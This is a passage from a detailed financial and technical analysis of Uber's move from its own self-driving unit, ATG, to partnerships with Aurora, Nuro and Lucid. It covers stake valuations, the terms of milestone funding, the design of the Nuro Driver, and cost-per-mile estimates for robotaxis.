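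Even this may be too generous. When two companies combine by exchanging shares, they bargain over how to divide the combined company, and neither loses anything by agreeing to a high headline value. Investors had valued Aurora at $2.5 billion in 2019. If its original business had still been worth that much, the same 40% would have been worth about $1.7 billion, including Uber's cash. The division is better evidence of how the two sides rated ATG, which supplied two-thirds of the employees and, excluding the cash, received a little over a third of the company.

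### Why the seller paid the buyer

ATG had twice as many staff as Aurora and little income. Its main income was $25 million a quarter from Toyota for joint work, according to the Uber results published by Collision Repair. At the rate of the first nine months of 2020, ATG and the smaller projects reported with it were losing Uber about $400 million a year. The cash Uber put into Aurora would therefore cover roughly one more year of ATG's losses, after which Aurora would have to find the money elsewhere.

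Under the deal, Uber made a single payment instead of continuing to fund ATG indefinitely. While Uber owned ATG, the unit's losses reduced the company's adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other items. Uber had promised investors that this measure would turn positive by the end of 2021. After the sale, Uber recorded only changes in the value of its Aurora shares, which adjusted EBITDA excluded.

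Uber reported its first positive adjusted EBITDA, $8 million, in the third quarter of 2021, followed by $86 million in the fourth. ATG and its sister projects had been losing about $100 million a quarter. If Uber had kept them and they had continued to lose that much, both results would have been negative, and Uber would have broken its promise to make adjusted EBITDA positive.

### Did the crash cause the exit?

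Uber's management did not give the crash as a reason for the sale. Khosrowshahi said at the time that ATG's team would now deliver on the promise of self-driving vehicles "even faster." His statement is weak evidence about the cause, because Uber was about to own a quarter of Aurora and had good reason to praise the unit it was handing over and to avoid mentioning a death. Uber's actions between the crash and the sale are better evidence.

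Uber spent more on its self-driving program in 2019 than in any earlier year. It raised $1 billion from outside investors, and in February 2020 it regained its permit to test in California. Uber probably would not have done these things if the crash had driven it out of the business. The NTSB had published its findings about ATG's weak safety culture in November 2019, but this second round of bad publicity did not stop Uber from expanding its tests.

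The pandemic then reduced Uber's ride bookings, which were 75% lower in the second quarter of 2020 than a year earlier. In May, Uber cut about 6,700 jobs, roughly a quarter of its workforce. Canadian Manufacturing's *Uber, hard hit by pandemic, sells its robot vehicle division* linked the sale that December to those losses and to Uber's need for a quicker path to profit.

The other businesses Uber gave up that year support this account. In May 2020 it handed Jump, its electric bike and scooter business, to the scooter company Lime and led a $170 million investment in Lime. In the same week as the ATG deal, it gave its flying taxi division, Elevate, to Joby Aviation and invested $75 million in Joby. Three times in eight months, Uber gave away a unit that was losing money, invested in the new owner and kept a stake. Elevate had never carried a passenger or killed anyone, so a fatal crash can't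 explain why Uber treated it the same way.

Lyft, Uber's main US competitor, also had a self-driving unit and also lost business when people stopped traveling, but its unit had no fatal crash. In April 2021, less than five months after Uber's announcement, Lyft agreed to sell the unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million. It told investors that the sale would save about $100 million a year and help it reach a profit sooner. Because the two companies had very different safety records, their similar decisions suggest that the cost of the work and the state of their finances were important reasons for selling.

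The pandemic explains the timing of the sale better than the decision to sell, because doubts about the program were older. The New York Times reported days after the crash that Khosrowshahi had considered closing the program when he took over in 2017. In August 2018, some investors were pressing Uber to sell it, according to The Information, a technology news site. After Uber went public in May 2019, its shareholders could see the unit's losses every quarter. ATG accounted for a small part of Uber's $8.5 billion loss in 2019, but it was one of the few large costs that Uber could cut without giving up any rides.

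Slow technical progress made the cost harder to defend. The Times reported that ATG's cars in Arizona were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between operator interventions, while Waymo reported an average of about 5,600 miles in California. The companies drove on different roads and counted interventions differently, so the real gap was probably smaller than the reported one, but differences in counting are unlikely to account for a factor of 400. In September 2020 The Information reported that ATG's cars still could not go much more than half a mile without a problem. By the time of the sale, Waymo was carrying members of the public near Phoenix in cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

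The lawsuit probably mattered less. Uber had settled it in shares almost three years before the sale, so the settlement took no cash from ATG. The unit did lose its leader and a year to distraction because of the lawsuit, and the expert's findings in 2019 raised the prospect of license fees. No reporting from December 2020 suggests that those fees prompted the deal.

The crash could still have contributed indirectly. ATG did no automated road testing anywhere for nine months, and none in California for close to two years. Testing first resumed on a one-mile loop. The delay was expensive for a unit that spent over $400 million a year, and it gave competitors time to pull ahead. But ATG was far behind Waymo before the crash, and its costs were already rising. The evidence supports the claim that the crash slowed the program and weakened the case for keeping it, but not that Uber left the business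 because of the crash. The examples of Lyft and Elevate suggest that Uber might well have sold ATG in 2020 or 2021 anyway.

### What became of the Aurora stake

Uber's 26% stake in Aurora was worth $2.6 billion at the price set in the deal. Aurora listed on the stock market in November 2021, and the stake's value has swung widely since then.

| Date | Value of Uber's Aurora shares |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $3.39 billion |
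| End of 2022 | $0.36 billion |
| End of 2023 | $1.43 billion |
| End of 2024 | $2.05 billion |
| End of 2025 | $1.25 billion |
| End of March 2026 | $1.34 billion |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from edgar.tools' *Note 2*, which reproduces part of Uber's annual report for 2025. The March 2026 figure is from 13foresight, a site that tracks shareholdings and lists Uber's holding at about 326 million shares. In 2022 Uber lost roughly $3 billion on paper as rising interest rates drove down the shares of companies without profits, more than ATG had cost it in all the years shown in the earlier table.

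Uber also expected the deal to provide self-driving cars for its app. But Aurora put freight trucks first and began driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025, so Uber had to look elsewhere for robotaxis.

In May 2025, Uber began to turn its Aurora shares into cash without selling them outright, by issuing exchangeable notes, which are bonds that the holder can swap for shares in another company. Uber (2025) announced an offering of $1 billion at zero interest, with an option for $150 million more. FinancialReports' *Uber Technologies, Inc Director's Dealing 2025* (2025) records that the buyer took up the option, bringing the total sold to $1.15 billion.

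Each $1,000 note can be exchanged for 117.6471 Aurora shares, according to Interactive Investor, a price of $8.50 a share. If Aurora trades at $12 when the notes fall due in May 2028, a holder will exchange each note for shares worth about $1,412, or their value in cash, and Uber will in effect have sold the shares at $8.50. If Aurora trades at $5, the shares will be worth $588, so the holder will ask for the $1,000 back. Lenders accepted zero interest in return for the chance of a gain.

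The exchange price was 16.1% above Aurora's share price at the time, a higher premium than Uber had sought, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Raises $1.2 Billion With Aurora-Linked Bond Deal*. Selling that many shares outright would probably have fetched less than the market price. But if Aurora's shares fall, Uber must still repay the notes in full while holding shares that have lost value. Uber also pledged about 48% of its Aurora shares as security and can't sell those while the notes are outstanding, unless the lenders' agreement releases them.

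In November 2025 Uber told investors it would sell its stakes in other companies over time, "partly to seed investments related to advancing AV commercialization," as quoted in TipRanks' *Uber says plans to opportunistically monetize our equity stakes over time*. Uber had already raised about $1.4 billion from such stakes that year. If that total included the Aurora notes, they made up most of it.

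Uber reportedly went further in August 2026 by selling 72 million Aurora shares at $6.62 each, according to Eastmoney's *优步据称以每股6.62美元的价格出售7200万股Aurora股票* (2026), a one-line report on a Chinese financial site. The sale would have raised about $477 million and left Uber with about 254 million shares, worth about $1.7 billion. The proceeds would nearly match Uber's total commitment to Nuro, although Uber has not publicly linked the two sums.

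## How the commitment of nearly $500 million to Nuro is made up

Uber announced in July 2025 that it would invest in Nuro as part of their robotaxi partnership with Lucid, but gave no figure for Nuro alone. PhocusWire quoted Uber's description of "multi-hundred-million dollar investments," which covered the whole deal.

A month later, Nuro completed its Series E, the funding round in which Uber first bought its shares. Nuro disclosed that Uber's investment depended on a schedule of technical and commercial targets, and that the round included part of that investment. The existence of conditions was therefore public ten months before Reuters reported on them in June 2026. Roy added the approximate total, some of the targets, and a second investment that neither company had announced.

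Both of Roy's anonymous sources described the second investment, but only one told him which targets remained and that Nuro had met the earlier ones on time. Such sources can have an interest in a story, and a startup benefits when people learn that a large company is backing it. Still, the total is plausible because it fits Uber's own vague description.

### The three parts

| Part | Timing | Amount |
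|---|---|---|
| Shares bought in the Series E | By August 2025 | Not public; probably less than $97 million (inferred) |
| Follow-on investment | Between August 2025 and June 2026 | Not public; "significantly larger" than the first |
| Milestone funding | As Nuro reaches agreed targets, into 2027 | Not public |
| **Total** | | **Close to $500 million** |

A follow-on investment is further money from an investor who already holds shares. Milestone funding is money that an investor promises but pays only when the recipient reaches an agreed target.

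It is unclear which money belongs to which part. Nuro's August 2025 statement implies that Uber's Series E purchase was an installment of the milestone investment. Uber may also have made some or all of the follow-on investment because Nuro had reached a target. Roy lists the parts separately and adds them together, so the total should not count any money twice.

The Next Web described the milestone payments as additional to the $500 million, but Roy's total includes them. Some targets were still unmet in June 2026, so Uber had paid Nuro less than $500 million by then.

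### What the Series E figures imply

Nuro raised its $203 million Series E in two steps. In April 2025, it announced the first $106 million, from investors including T. Rowe Price, Fidelity, Tiger Global, Greylock and XN (Nuro, 2025). In August, it announced another $97 million and named Uber, the chipmaker Nvidia, the Scottish investment firm Baillie Gifford and three venture capital firms as additional investors.

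If Uber joined only in the second step, it paid less than $97 million, because it shared that step with the other new names. The rest of the commitment then follows by subtraction:

$500 million − $97 million = $403 million

The follow-on investment and the milestone funding would together come to at least about $403 million, or four-fifths of the total. This is an inference from Nuro's announcements, and neither company has published such a figure. It assumes a total of $500 million, though the commitment is only described as "close to" that amount. If the true total is $480 million, the minimum is $383 million.

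Uber might have joined the round earlier, in April, when Nuro said that unnamed "strategic partners" had taken part and that it would identify them in an upcoming partnership announcement. In July it announced its partnership with Uber and Lucid. But Reuters called Uber a new investor in August, and Nuro described Uber's investment as part of the July partnership, so the later date is more likely. Even if Uber did join in April, it can't have supplied the whole $203 million. The other two parts must still total at least $297 million, so most of the commitment lies outside the round.

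The split between the follow-on investment and the milestone funding matters more, because it determines how much Uber could withhold if Nuro failed. That split is not public. If Uber paid $60 million in the Series E, a follow-on investment of $120 million would leave $320 million in milestone funding, almost two-thirds of the total, while one of $340 million would leave only $100 million. Both splits fit Roy's description, but the first would protect Uber much better.

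PhocusWire also cited reports that Uber would invest $300 million in Nuro. That figure is doubtful because Uber's initial investment in Lucid, agreed in the same month, was also $300 million, and someone may have confused the two companies.

The same mistake is even easier to make now, because Uber has since raised its investment in Lucid to $500 million. That money bought shares in a carmaker and is separate from the nearly $500 million for Nuro. Uber's commitments to the two companies come to about $1 billion, not counting the cost of any cars.

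### Nuro's valuation and Uber's share of the company

The Series E valued Nuro at $6 billion. That was 30% below its $8.6 billion valuation after a 2021 round whose investors included SoftBank and Google, according to *Self-Driving Startup Nuro Raises $106 Million at Lower Valuation* (Lung, 2025). A Nuro spokesperson told Reuters that the change reflected broader market conditions. Many startups that raised money in the 2021 boom later accepted lower valuations, but Nuro had also switched from delivery vehicles to licensing, so investors in 2025 were valuing a different business.

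Financial investors accepted Nuro's $6 billion valuation in April, before Uber announced its partnership with the company. That makes it somewhat more reliable than the $7.25 billion valuation of ATG in 2019, which came from investors with close ties to Uber. But it isn't fully independent, because Lung reports that all five investors Nuro named in April already owned shares, so they had a reason to avoid an even lower price.

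At a $6 billion valuation, $97 million would buy about 1.6% of Nuro. If Uber pays the full $500 million and receives all its shares at the same price, it will own about 8%. The actual stake could be higher or lower, because the price of the follow-on investment and the terms of the milestone payments are not public.

Uber's share of Aurora was much larger than its share of Nuro, mainly because Uber gave Aurora its self-driving unit, ATG. Uber has no such unit to give Nuro, and it is one of many investors in Nuro, which had raised more than $2.3 billion by August 2025.

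### How milestone funding works

An investor and a developer first agree on a list of targets, the payment for each, and the evidence that will show the developer has reached it. The developer works toward the first target with money it already has, then submits the evidence. The investor checks it and pays, usually receiving shares in return at a price set in the contract or by a later funding round. If the developer misses a target, the contract may let the investor keep its money, or the two sides may agree on a new deadline.

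The arrangement mainly protects the investor. Suppose an investor plans to put $300 million into a developer that must pass two tests. The developer has a 70% chance of passing each test and becomes worthless if it fails either one. It has a 49% chance of passing both.

| Result | Chance | Loss if the investor pays everything at the start | Loss if it pays $100 million at the start and after each test passed |
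|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the first test | 30% | $300 million | $100 million |
| Passes the first, fails the second | 21% | $300 million | $200 million |
| Passes both | 49% | None | None |
| **Average loss** | | **$153 million** | **$72 million** |

Paying in stages cuts the average loss by more than half in this example because the investor stops paying once it learns that the project has failed. It does not make the developer more likely to succeed.

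The developer also gets some protection if the investor is bound to pay, because it knows how much money it will receive when it succeeds and doesn't have to find a new backer at each stage. Roy describes Uber's money as "crucial runway" for Nuro, meaning that it gives Nuro more time before it runs out of cash. In return, the developer may give up part of its future gains. If a contract fixed the share price at Nuro's $6 billion valuation and success raised the company's value to $9 billion, a $100 million payment would buy shares worth about $150 million.

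One of Roy's sources said that the remaining money depended on these targets:

- driverless testing, which Nuro planned for later in 2026
- carrying passengers in driverless cars, expected by the end of 2026
- expanding the service in 2027

Nuro appears to have reached the first of these targets in November 2026, when the partners announced driverless testing. The partners have not disclosed whether Uber has made the corresponding payment or exactly how any target is worded. The wording could matter a great deal. For example, a contract might count an Uber employee as a passenger, or might instead require rides for the general public.

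### How milestone funding can go wrong

A payment tied to a date gives the developer a reason to hurry. Driverless testing is an especially sensitive target because it removes the person who would catch the software's mistakes. Engineers who think the car needs another three months of testing may have to persuade the company to risk a payment worth tens of millions of dollars. A developer can also meet the target without making much progress by sending a few cars around an easy area at quiet times of day.

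ATG had no investor paying it by milestone in 2018, but it still cut its test crews to one person to put more cars on the road. A better target would require evidence of safety as well as a date, such as a low rate of serious errors over a set number of miles, confirmed by an outside reviewer. Uber's contract with Nuro may contain conditions like these, but the targets Roy's source described cover only what the cars must do and roughly when. There is no public evidence that the payments have led Nuro to take unsafe shortcuts. Nuro also needs permits from California regulators, who have no stake in the payment schedule.

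Delay creates a different problem, because the developer's payment is held back just when it needs more money. For example, if a developer spends $30 million a month and reaches the target for a $100 million payment six months late, it would have to find $180 million to cover the extra months. Other investors will know that its main backer hasn't paid, and they will probably demand a lower share price. The developer could cut staff instead, but that may delay the work further. An investor that depends on the developer might then pay anyway, which would make the condition much less useful.

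Uber depends on Nuro as both an investor and the main customer for the planned robotaxi service, which gives it conflicting incentives. It wants the cars on its app soon, so it may be lenient in judging whether Nuro has met a target. But it also helps decide how quickly the service expands. If Uber opened fewer cities in 2027, or Lucid delivered cars late, Nuro could miss the expansion target even if its software worked well. A carefully written contract would excuse Nuro for delays its partners caused, but it is not public whether this one does.

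The expansion target is most at risk from this problem. Nuro can do much of the work for driverless testing itself, subject to permits, but it can't expand a ride service without cars and passengers.

### What Uber's accounts show

Uber's accounts do not give a separate figure for its Nuro shares. The investments note in its 2025 annual report, reproduced by edgar.tools, names its larger holdings, including Aurora and the Chinese ride service Didi, and groups most of its other stakes in private companies as "Other." That group grew from $608 million at the end of 2024 to $1,455 million at the end of 2025. It reached $1,800 million at the end of March 2026, according to Uber's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to US regulators.

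Part of that growth came from rising valuations. The amounts Uber originally paid for its private stakes, which exclude those gains, rose by $979 million over the same 15 months. Uber bought $332 million of private companies' shares in the first quarter of 2026 alone. These totals are large enough to include the payments Roy described, but they also cover Uber's investments in other companies, so they don't show how much went to Nuro.

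Uber's accounts give a good indication of how it values its Nuro shares. Uber records most private stakes at the price it paid, and changes that value when the company that issued the shares sells similar ones at a different price or when Uber decides the stake has lost value. For a small group of private stakes, Uber instead estimates a new value each period. That group grew in 2025 only because its existing stakes rose in value, so it almost certainly doesn't include the Nuro shares Uber bought that year.

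Suppose Uber paid $60 million for shares in the Series E and Nuro later sold similar shares at a price 50% higher. Uber would record its stake at $90 million and report a gain of $30 million, without receiving any cash. Between such sales, the recorded value would normally stay the same, whereas the value of Uber's Aurora shares changes daily with the stock market. A steady figure for Nuro in Uber's accounts would therefore be weak evidence that Nuro was doing well.

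The accounts also contain no figure for money that Uber has promised Nuro but not yet paid. *Note 14* of the 2025 annual report, which covers commitments and possible liabilities, deals mainly with lawsuits and taxes and does not mention Nuro. This omission is only weak evidence against Roy's report, because Uber owes nothing for a target that Nuro hasn't reached, and companies don't have to itemize sums too small to matter to shareholders. Even the full $500 million is less than 1% of Uber's total assets of about $60 billion. In August 2026, Uber said it expected to commit more than $10 billion to self-driving cars over the coming years, and named Nuro as a partner without saying how much it would get.

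### Whether Uber has any control over Nuro

When Uber gave ATG to Aurora, it announced that Khosrowshahi would join Aurora's board. Neither Nuro's funding announcements nor Roy's report mentions a board seat for Uber, and Uber's voting rights are not public. A stake of 8% or less would normally give it little power in a shareholder vote, although investors in private companies often negotiate the right to see financial information or block certain decisions. Uber can also influence Nuro by withholding milestone payments and deciding how many of the cars to put into service.

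The companies also haven't disclosed whether Nuro promised Uber any exclusive rights. According to PhocusWire, Khosrowshahi described the robotaxi program as "purpose-built just for the Uber platform," which suggests that these cars will serve only Uber's customers. But Nuro still offers the Nuro Driver to carmakers and other ride services, including for personally owned cars, which it could hardly do if Uber had exclusive rights to the whole system. A narrower restriction, such as a ban on supplying Lyft for a few years, would be consistent with everything the companies have announced.

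## What Nuro, Lucid and Uber each do

When Uber owned ATG, it wrote the driving software, fitted the sensors and ran the test cars itself. Under the July 2025 agreement, Lucid builds the car, Nuro supplies the automated driving system, and Uber runs the fleet and finds the passengers.

### From delivery vehicles to licensed software

Dave Ferguson and Jiajun Zhu founded Nuro to carry goods rather than people, which is easier in some ways because a vehicle without passengers can brake hard without hurting anyone inside and can take slower routes. Nuro's R2 had no seats, steering wheel or pedals and a top speed of 25 mph. Federal standards required mirrors and a windshield, which are of little use in an unoccupied vehicle, and NHTSA granted Nuro's request for an exemption in February 2020. That December, Nuro got the first permit California's DMV had granted for commercial driverless vehicles,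 and it still advertises both approvals.

Uber first worked with Nuro on food delivery. In September 2022 the two companies signed a ten-year agreement for Nuro's vehicles to carry Uber Eats orders, starting in Mountain View and Houston. Two months later Nuro laid off about a fifth of its staff. In May 2023 it cut another 30% and put off mass production of its next delivery vehicle. *Nuro* (2026), a technical compilation on a personal website, lists Nuro's headcount as about 1,400 at its peak in late 2022 and about 1,009 in January 2026.

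Nuro announced in September 2024 that it would license the Nuro Driver to carmakers and ride services. Nuro's Tilo Schwarz gave the technical reason in an interview with Dickmann (2026), saying that software designed around a company's own vehicle can be hard to use in others, whereas a human driver can switch cars and adapt quickly. He said Nuro had since fitted its system to two new vehicle models in a year.

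The layoffs suggest that money mattered at least as much. Nuro had been paying to develop software, design vehicles and run a delivery service before it had much revenue. With licensing, other companies handle the factories and fleets, and Nuro can earn fees from the same software in many kinds of vehicle.

Nuro reported more than a million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Nuro Expands Autonomous Technology Leadership with a New Business Model* (2024). That is a good sign, but the distance is far too short to measure the risk of a fatal crash, because there is roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven on American roads.

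### How the Nuro Driver works

Nuro once built its own radar and lidar because it could not buy any that were good enough. It now uses large automotive suppliers' parts, which are easier to replace and to fit to different cars.

*Nuro Driver's next-gen sensor architecture revealed* (Awan, 2025) describes four kinds of camera: ultra-long-range, long-range, short-range and one for traffic lights. The ultra-long-range camera covers only 30 degrees from side to side, so it can show distant objects in more detail. In an image 4,000 pixels wide, a person half a meter across and 200 meters away would fill about 19 pixels with a 30-degree view but only five with a 120-degree view, which may be too few to tell the person from a post.

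The lidar is solid-state, so it has no spinning parts to wear out. Imaging radar, which has finer resolution than ordinary car radar, picks out small, distant objects in bad weather. The car also has a microphone to detect sirens.

All this data goes to a Thor, a car computer made by Nvidia. Nuro (2024) expected a single central chip to make the system more efficient. Nvidia supplies the lowest layers of software, such as the code that communicates with the hardware, and Nuro writes everything above them. Cole explains in *Ready to Roll* that Nuro also trains its models on Nvidia processors in data centers.

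The Nuro Driver needs a map, but a fairly inexpensive one. According to Nuro, the system compares the map with what its sensors detect and can respond when a lane or traffic signal has changed.

A learned model does much of the driving. Schwarz gave the example of a police officer waving at traffic. Programmers can't write a rule for every possible gesture, but a neural network can learn from examples. However, if a network turns images directly into steering, engineers have little to inspect when it makes a mistake. Nuro therefore has its software also list the objects around the car, with each one's type and movement. Engineers can use the list to measure, say, how reliably the system detects pedestrians in rain, and conventional code can use it to check the learned model's planned actions.

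In a simplified example, the model plans to continue at 30 mph while a pedestrian walks toward the lane. The checking code projects both paths, finds that they cross in two seconds and rejects the plan, so the car has to slow down or choose another path. Nuro also describes a second set of driving software that runs in parallel as a backup.

These checks depend on the information they receive. In Tempe, ATG's software detected Elaine Herzberg but kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's path. A check that relied on the same prediction would have approved the plan. A stricter check that assumed anyone near the lane might step into it would have slowed the car in time, but it would also have slowed the car for everyone waiting at a curb. The value of Nuro's checks depends on how the company balances caution against unnecessary slowing, which its general descriptions don't explain.

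Schwarz's claim about testing deserves some skepticism for the same reason. Nuro sorts driving into classes of situation, such as merging or yielding. He said that a car on the road should meet only new instances of these classes, never a new class, "because the taxonomy should be complete." The goal is sensible, but it is hard to know when a list of situations is complete. ATG's engineers had also sorted the road into categories, and had not allowed for a pedestrian who intended to cross away from a crosswalk.

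When the Nuro Driver meets something it can't handle, it has to slow the car down or stop it safely on its own. Nuro's remote operators can then take control if necessary. They can help when a car has stopped at a confusing road closure, but they react too slowly to help when someone runs into the street. If the video takes half a second to arrive and the operator needs another 1.5 seconds to react, a car at 30 mph travels about 27 meters before the operator responds.

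The car must also cope with its own faults. Nuro tests this by causing faults deliberately, for instance by cutting off a sensor's data in simulation or creating a real fault in a car on a closed track.

### How Lucid builds the robotaxi

Lucid plans to install Nuro's sensors and computer while it assembles the Gravity at its factory in Casa Grande, Arizona. By contrast, Jaguar built complete cars for Waymo, and workers at another plant then partly dismantled them to add Waymo's equipment. Installing the equipment during assembly should be cheaper and leave fewer connections that could fail.

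The Nuro Driver controls the Gravity through a small set of signals for steering, braking and acceleration, and the car sends back information about its condition. This connection needs careful design to avoid conflicting commands, which were part of the reason ATG switched off the Volvo's emergency braking. Lucid and Nuro can resolve such conflicts while they design the car, which ATG couldn't do because it was modifying a finished Volvo.

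In January 2026 the partners showed a "production-intent" robotaxi, one built to the design they mean to manufacture. The Next Web reported that Lucid expected to start producing the commercial version late that year. The 100 or so cars already on the road are test vehicles.

### The order and Uber's stake in Lucid

The July 2025 agreement covered 20,000 Gravity SUVs over six years. Press accounts disagree on whether that was a minimum or a maximum. The Next Web wrote "at least 20,000," while Electrek's *Uber begins early test rides of Lucid Gravity robotaxis* says "up to 20,000." Only a minimum would guarantee Lucid any sales.

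In March 2026 Lucid was in advanced talks with Uber about robotaxis based on Lucid's cheaper midsize models. Lucid (2026) expected that program to be about as large as the Gravity one at first and to grow later. In April Uber raised its commitment to at least 35,000 vehicles, including midsize ones. TTNews' *Uber Offers Robotaxis in Houston to Take On Waymo* describes this as a purchase commitment. Spread over six years, 35,000 vehicles would be about 5,800 a year, or 40% of Lucid's delivery rate in the first nine months of 2026.

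Uber has increased its investment in Lucid from $300 million to $500 million. The investment has probably done badly financially. Lucid's shares fell from about $20 in October 2025 to $3.46 on November 4, 2026. If Uber paid $20 a share for its first $300 million, those shares were worth about $52 million by then. Lucid as a whole was worth about $1.4 billion, less than three times what Uber had invested. But Uber also wanted a supplier of robotaxis, and its money helps keep Lucid in business.

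### Lucid's finances and the midsize delay

Lucid built 13,228 cars in the first nine months of 2026 and delivered 10,852. *Lucid (LCID) Q3 deliveries drop 7% as it slashes production by 38%* (Lambert, 2026) attributes much of the gap to a problem with a second-row seat supplier, which held up Gravity deliveries for 29 days early in the year. In June Lucid laid off 18% of its staff and ended the second shift at Casa Grande. It also dropped its target of 25,000 to 27,000 cars for the year. It built only 2,954 cars in the third quarter so that it could sell the ones it already had.

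The factory therefore has room for Uber's order. Lucid's difficulty is paying its bills until the order brings in money. *Lucid's Cosmos Delayed Until Next Year* (Kalmowitz, 2026) reports that in August the company announced a $1 billion net loss for the second quarter and postponed the Cosmos, its first midsize car, until 2027. Its chief executive, Silvio Napoli, repeated in November that production was due in the second half of 2027. The target price is still under $50,000, according to Potter in *Lucid's Sub-$50,000 Electric SUV Is Coming Into Focus In New Teaser*.

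The delay affects Uber because it can't receive midsize robotaxis before Lucid starts making midsize cars. Until then, every car Uber adds to the fleet will be a Gravity.

Lucid used 30% less cash in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second (Lucid, 2026). Revenue was $350 million, about 4% more than a year earlier. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, Lucid's main shareholder, increased a loan to the company by $1.75 billion, bringing the money available to Lucid to $3.75 billion. Lucid expects this money to last into the fourth quarter of 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026).

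Earlier results support that estimate. Lucid (2025) reported having about $5.5 billion available in the autumn of 2025, also counting a loan it had not yet drawn. That total has since fallen to $3.75 billion, even though the Saudi fund lent Lucid another $1.75 billion, so Lucid appears to have used at least $3.5 billion in a year. At the same rate, the remaining money would last about 13 months from the end of September 2026, which leaves little or no margin if the midsize car is late again. However, the fund has repeatedly provided more money, and Lucid's future depends more on whether the fund keeps doing so than on Uber's $500 million.

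### Who owns and looks after the cars

Uber plans to own the robotaxis and operate the service, probably with help from an outside fleet company. Uber will therefore have to pay for the cleaning, charging, repairs and parking that its drivers now handle.

Uber has signed a multiyear lease on a 50,000-square-foot depot in Houston. Construction should begin there in early 2027, and the depot will have 40 fast chargers and 15 maintenance bays. Uber and a fleet partner, which it had not named by June 2026, will charge, clean and repair the cars there. Nuro (2026) also mentions a separate "pitstop," which TTNews describes as a place for charging.

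The depot will have four megawatts of power, according to InsideEVs' *After San Francisco, The Lucid Gravity Robotaxi Eyes Its Next Big Market*. With all 40 chargers in use, that is 100 kilowatts each, a quarter of what a Gravity can accept. That is still plenty, because a robotaxi that drives 200 miles a day at three miles per kilowatt-hour would need about 67 kilowatt-hours, or 40 minutes at a charger. At full power for 12 hours a day, the depot could charge about 700 cars.

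Space is likely to run out first. A parked car needs roughly 325 square feet, including room to drive in and out. If the depot's 50,000 square feet covers the whole site, it could hold about 150 cars, or fewer with maintenance bays. Any other cars the depot served would have to be on the road or parked elsewhere. If each depot served only 150 cars, a fleet of 35,000 would need more than 230 depots.

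### How riders get a robotaxi

Riders will be able to order the Gravity robotaxis only through Uber's app. For each request, the app has to check that the whole trip is inside the area where the Nuro Driver can operate and that a robotaxi with enough charge is nearby. If not, Uber can send a human driver. Uber already offers Waymo's cars this way in Austin and Atlanta, where riders can't insist on a robotaxi but can change a setting to make one more likely.

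Picking people up is harder for a robotaxi than for a human driver, who can call the rider or wave from across the street. The robotaxi has to find a safe place to stop that the rider can also reach. The test rides for Uber employees that began in April 2026 were partly meant to test pickups and drop-offs.

Having human drivers should also help Uber keep its robotaxis busy. If a city needs 200 cars for most of the day and 1,000 on a Friday evening, Uber could buy 200 robotaxis, keep them working all day and rely on human drivers to meet the extra demand. A company with only robotaxis would have to buy 1,000 and leave most of them idle the rest of the time, or make its Friday customers wait.

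### What 35,000 cars would cost

Neither Uber nor Lucid has disclosed the price of a robotaxi, but the passenger version of the Gravity starts at $81,750, according to Kothari. The estimates below show several possible mixes of the Gravity and a midsize car. They use $81,750 for each Gravity and $50,000 for each midsize car, plus an assumed $20,000 per vehicle for self-driving equipment.

| Assumed order | Cars alone | Cars with equipment |
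|---|---|---|
| 35,000 Gravity | $2.86 billion | $3.56 billion |
| 20,000 Gravity, 15,000 midsize | $2.39 billion | $3.09 billion |
| 10,000 Gravity, 25,000 midsize | $2.07 billion | $2.77 billion |

Uber has committed about $1 billion to buying shares in Lucid and Nuro. The cars would cost roughly three times as much, although the investments have received more attention. Even with a 20% discount on the cars in the middle row, the total would still be about $2.6 billion.

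Uber can afford the $3.09 billion. It will pay for the cars gradually, and over six years the total averages about $515 million a year, compared with operating income of $1.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. It could also borrow against the cars or have fleet partners buy some of them. Lenders may be cautious, though, because a used robotaxi has fewer possible buyers than an ordinary used car and is worth much less if Nuro stops supporting its software.

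### What one robotaxi costs per mile

The next example compares a Gravity robotaxi that drives 100 miles a day with one that drives 200. Both carry a passenger for 60% of their miles and drive the rest empty, to pickups or to the depot. All the inputs except the Gravity's price are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Cost per day | 100 miles a day | 200 miles a day |
|---|---|---|
| Car and equipment ($101,750 over five years) | $56 | $56 |
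| Interest | $10 | $10 |
| Insurance | $25 | $25 |
| Cleaning, parking and depot | $30 | $30 |
| Remote staff (one person per 20 cars, at $40 an hour) | $48 | $48 |
| Electricity, tires and repairs (20 cents a mile) | $20 | $40 |
| Fee to Nuro (20 cents a mile) | $20 | $40 |
| **Total** | **$209** | **$249** |
| **Cost per mile with a passenger** | **$3.48** | **$2.08** |

Suppose a human driver costs Uber $2.50 per passenger mile ($2.00 in pay and 50 cents for insurance). The pay also has to cover the driver's car, fuel and unpaid miles. The robotaxi is then much more expensive at 100 miles a day, costs the same at about 154, and is cheaper at 200. Driving 200 miles at a city average of 15 mph takes more than 13 hours, so the car has to be in demand from morning until late evening.

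The Gravity has a range of up to 450 miles, which Kothari suggests could mean fewer charging stops and more time earning fares. A car that drives 200 miles a day could do all its charging at night, when few people want rides.

Changing one assumption at a time for the car that drives 200 miles a day gives these results:

| Change | Cost per passenger mile |
|---|---|
| No change | $2.08 |
| Midsize car at $70,000, including equipment | $1.90 |
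| Electricity costs twice as much (14 cents a mile instead of 7) | $2.19 |
| Car wears out after 250,000 miles | $2.28 |
| Nuro's fee is 40 cents a mile | $2.41 |
| One remote worker per 10 cars | $2.48 |
| Passenger on board for 50% of miles | $2.49 |

The cheaper midsize car saves only 18 cents a mile. Either doubling the remote staff or driving somewhat more often without a passenger would add more than twice that and use up nearly all of the robotaxi's advantage. The midsize car's delay therefore hurts the economics of each ride less than it first appears, provided the Gravity cars stay busy. At 100 miles a day, even the midsize car would cost $3.13 per passenger mile.

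Local driver pay matters as much as any feature of the car. In a city where a human driver costs Uber $1.75 per passenger mile, the robotaxi would cost more than the driver in every case in the table. None of these figures include a safety operator. At $40 an hour for 13 hours, an operator would add more than $4 to the cost of each passenger mile, so Uber can't save money on drivers until the cars carry passengers without an operator.

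## Testing, permits and responsibility for safety in the Bay Area and Houston

Safety operators correct the software's mistakes, but their pay makes a robotaxi unprofitable. Nuro tested the Gravity on public roads with operators for almost a year before the partners announced tests without them in November 2026.

### How the tests progressed

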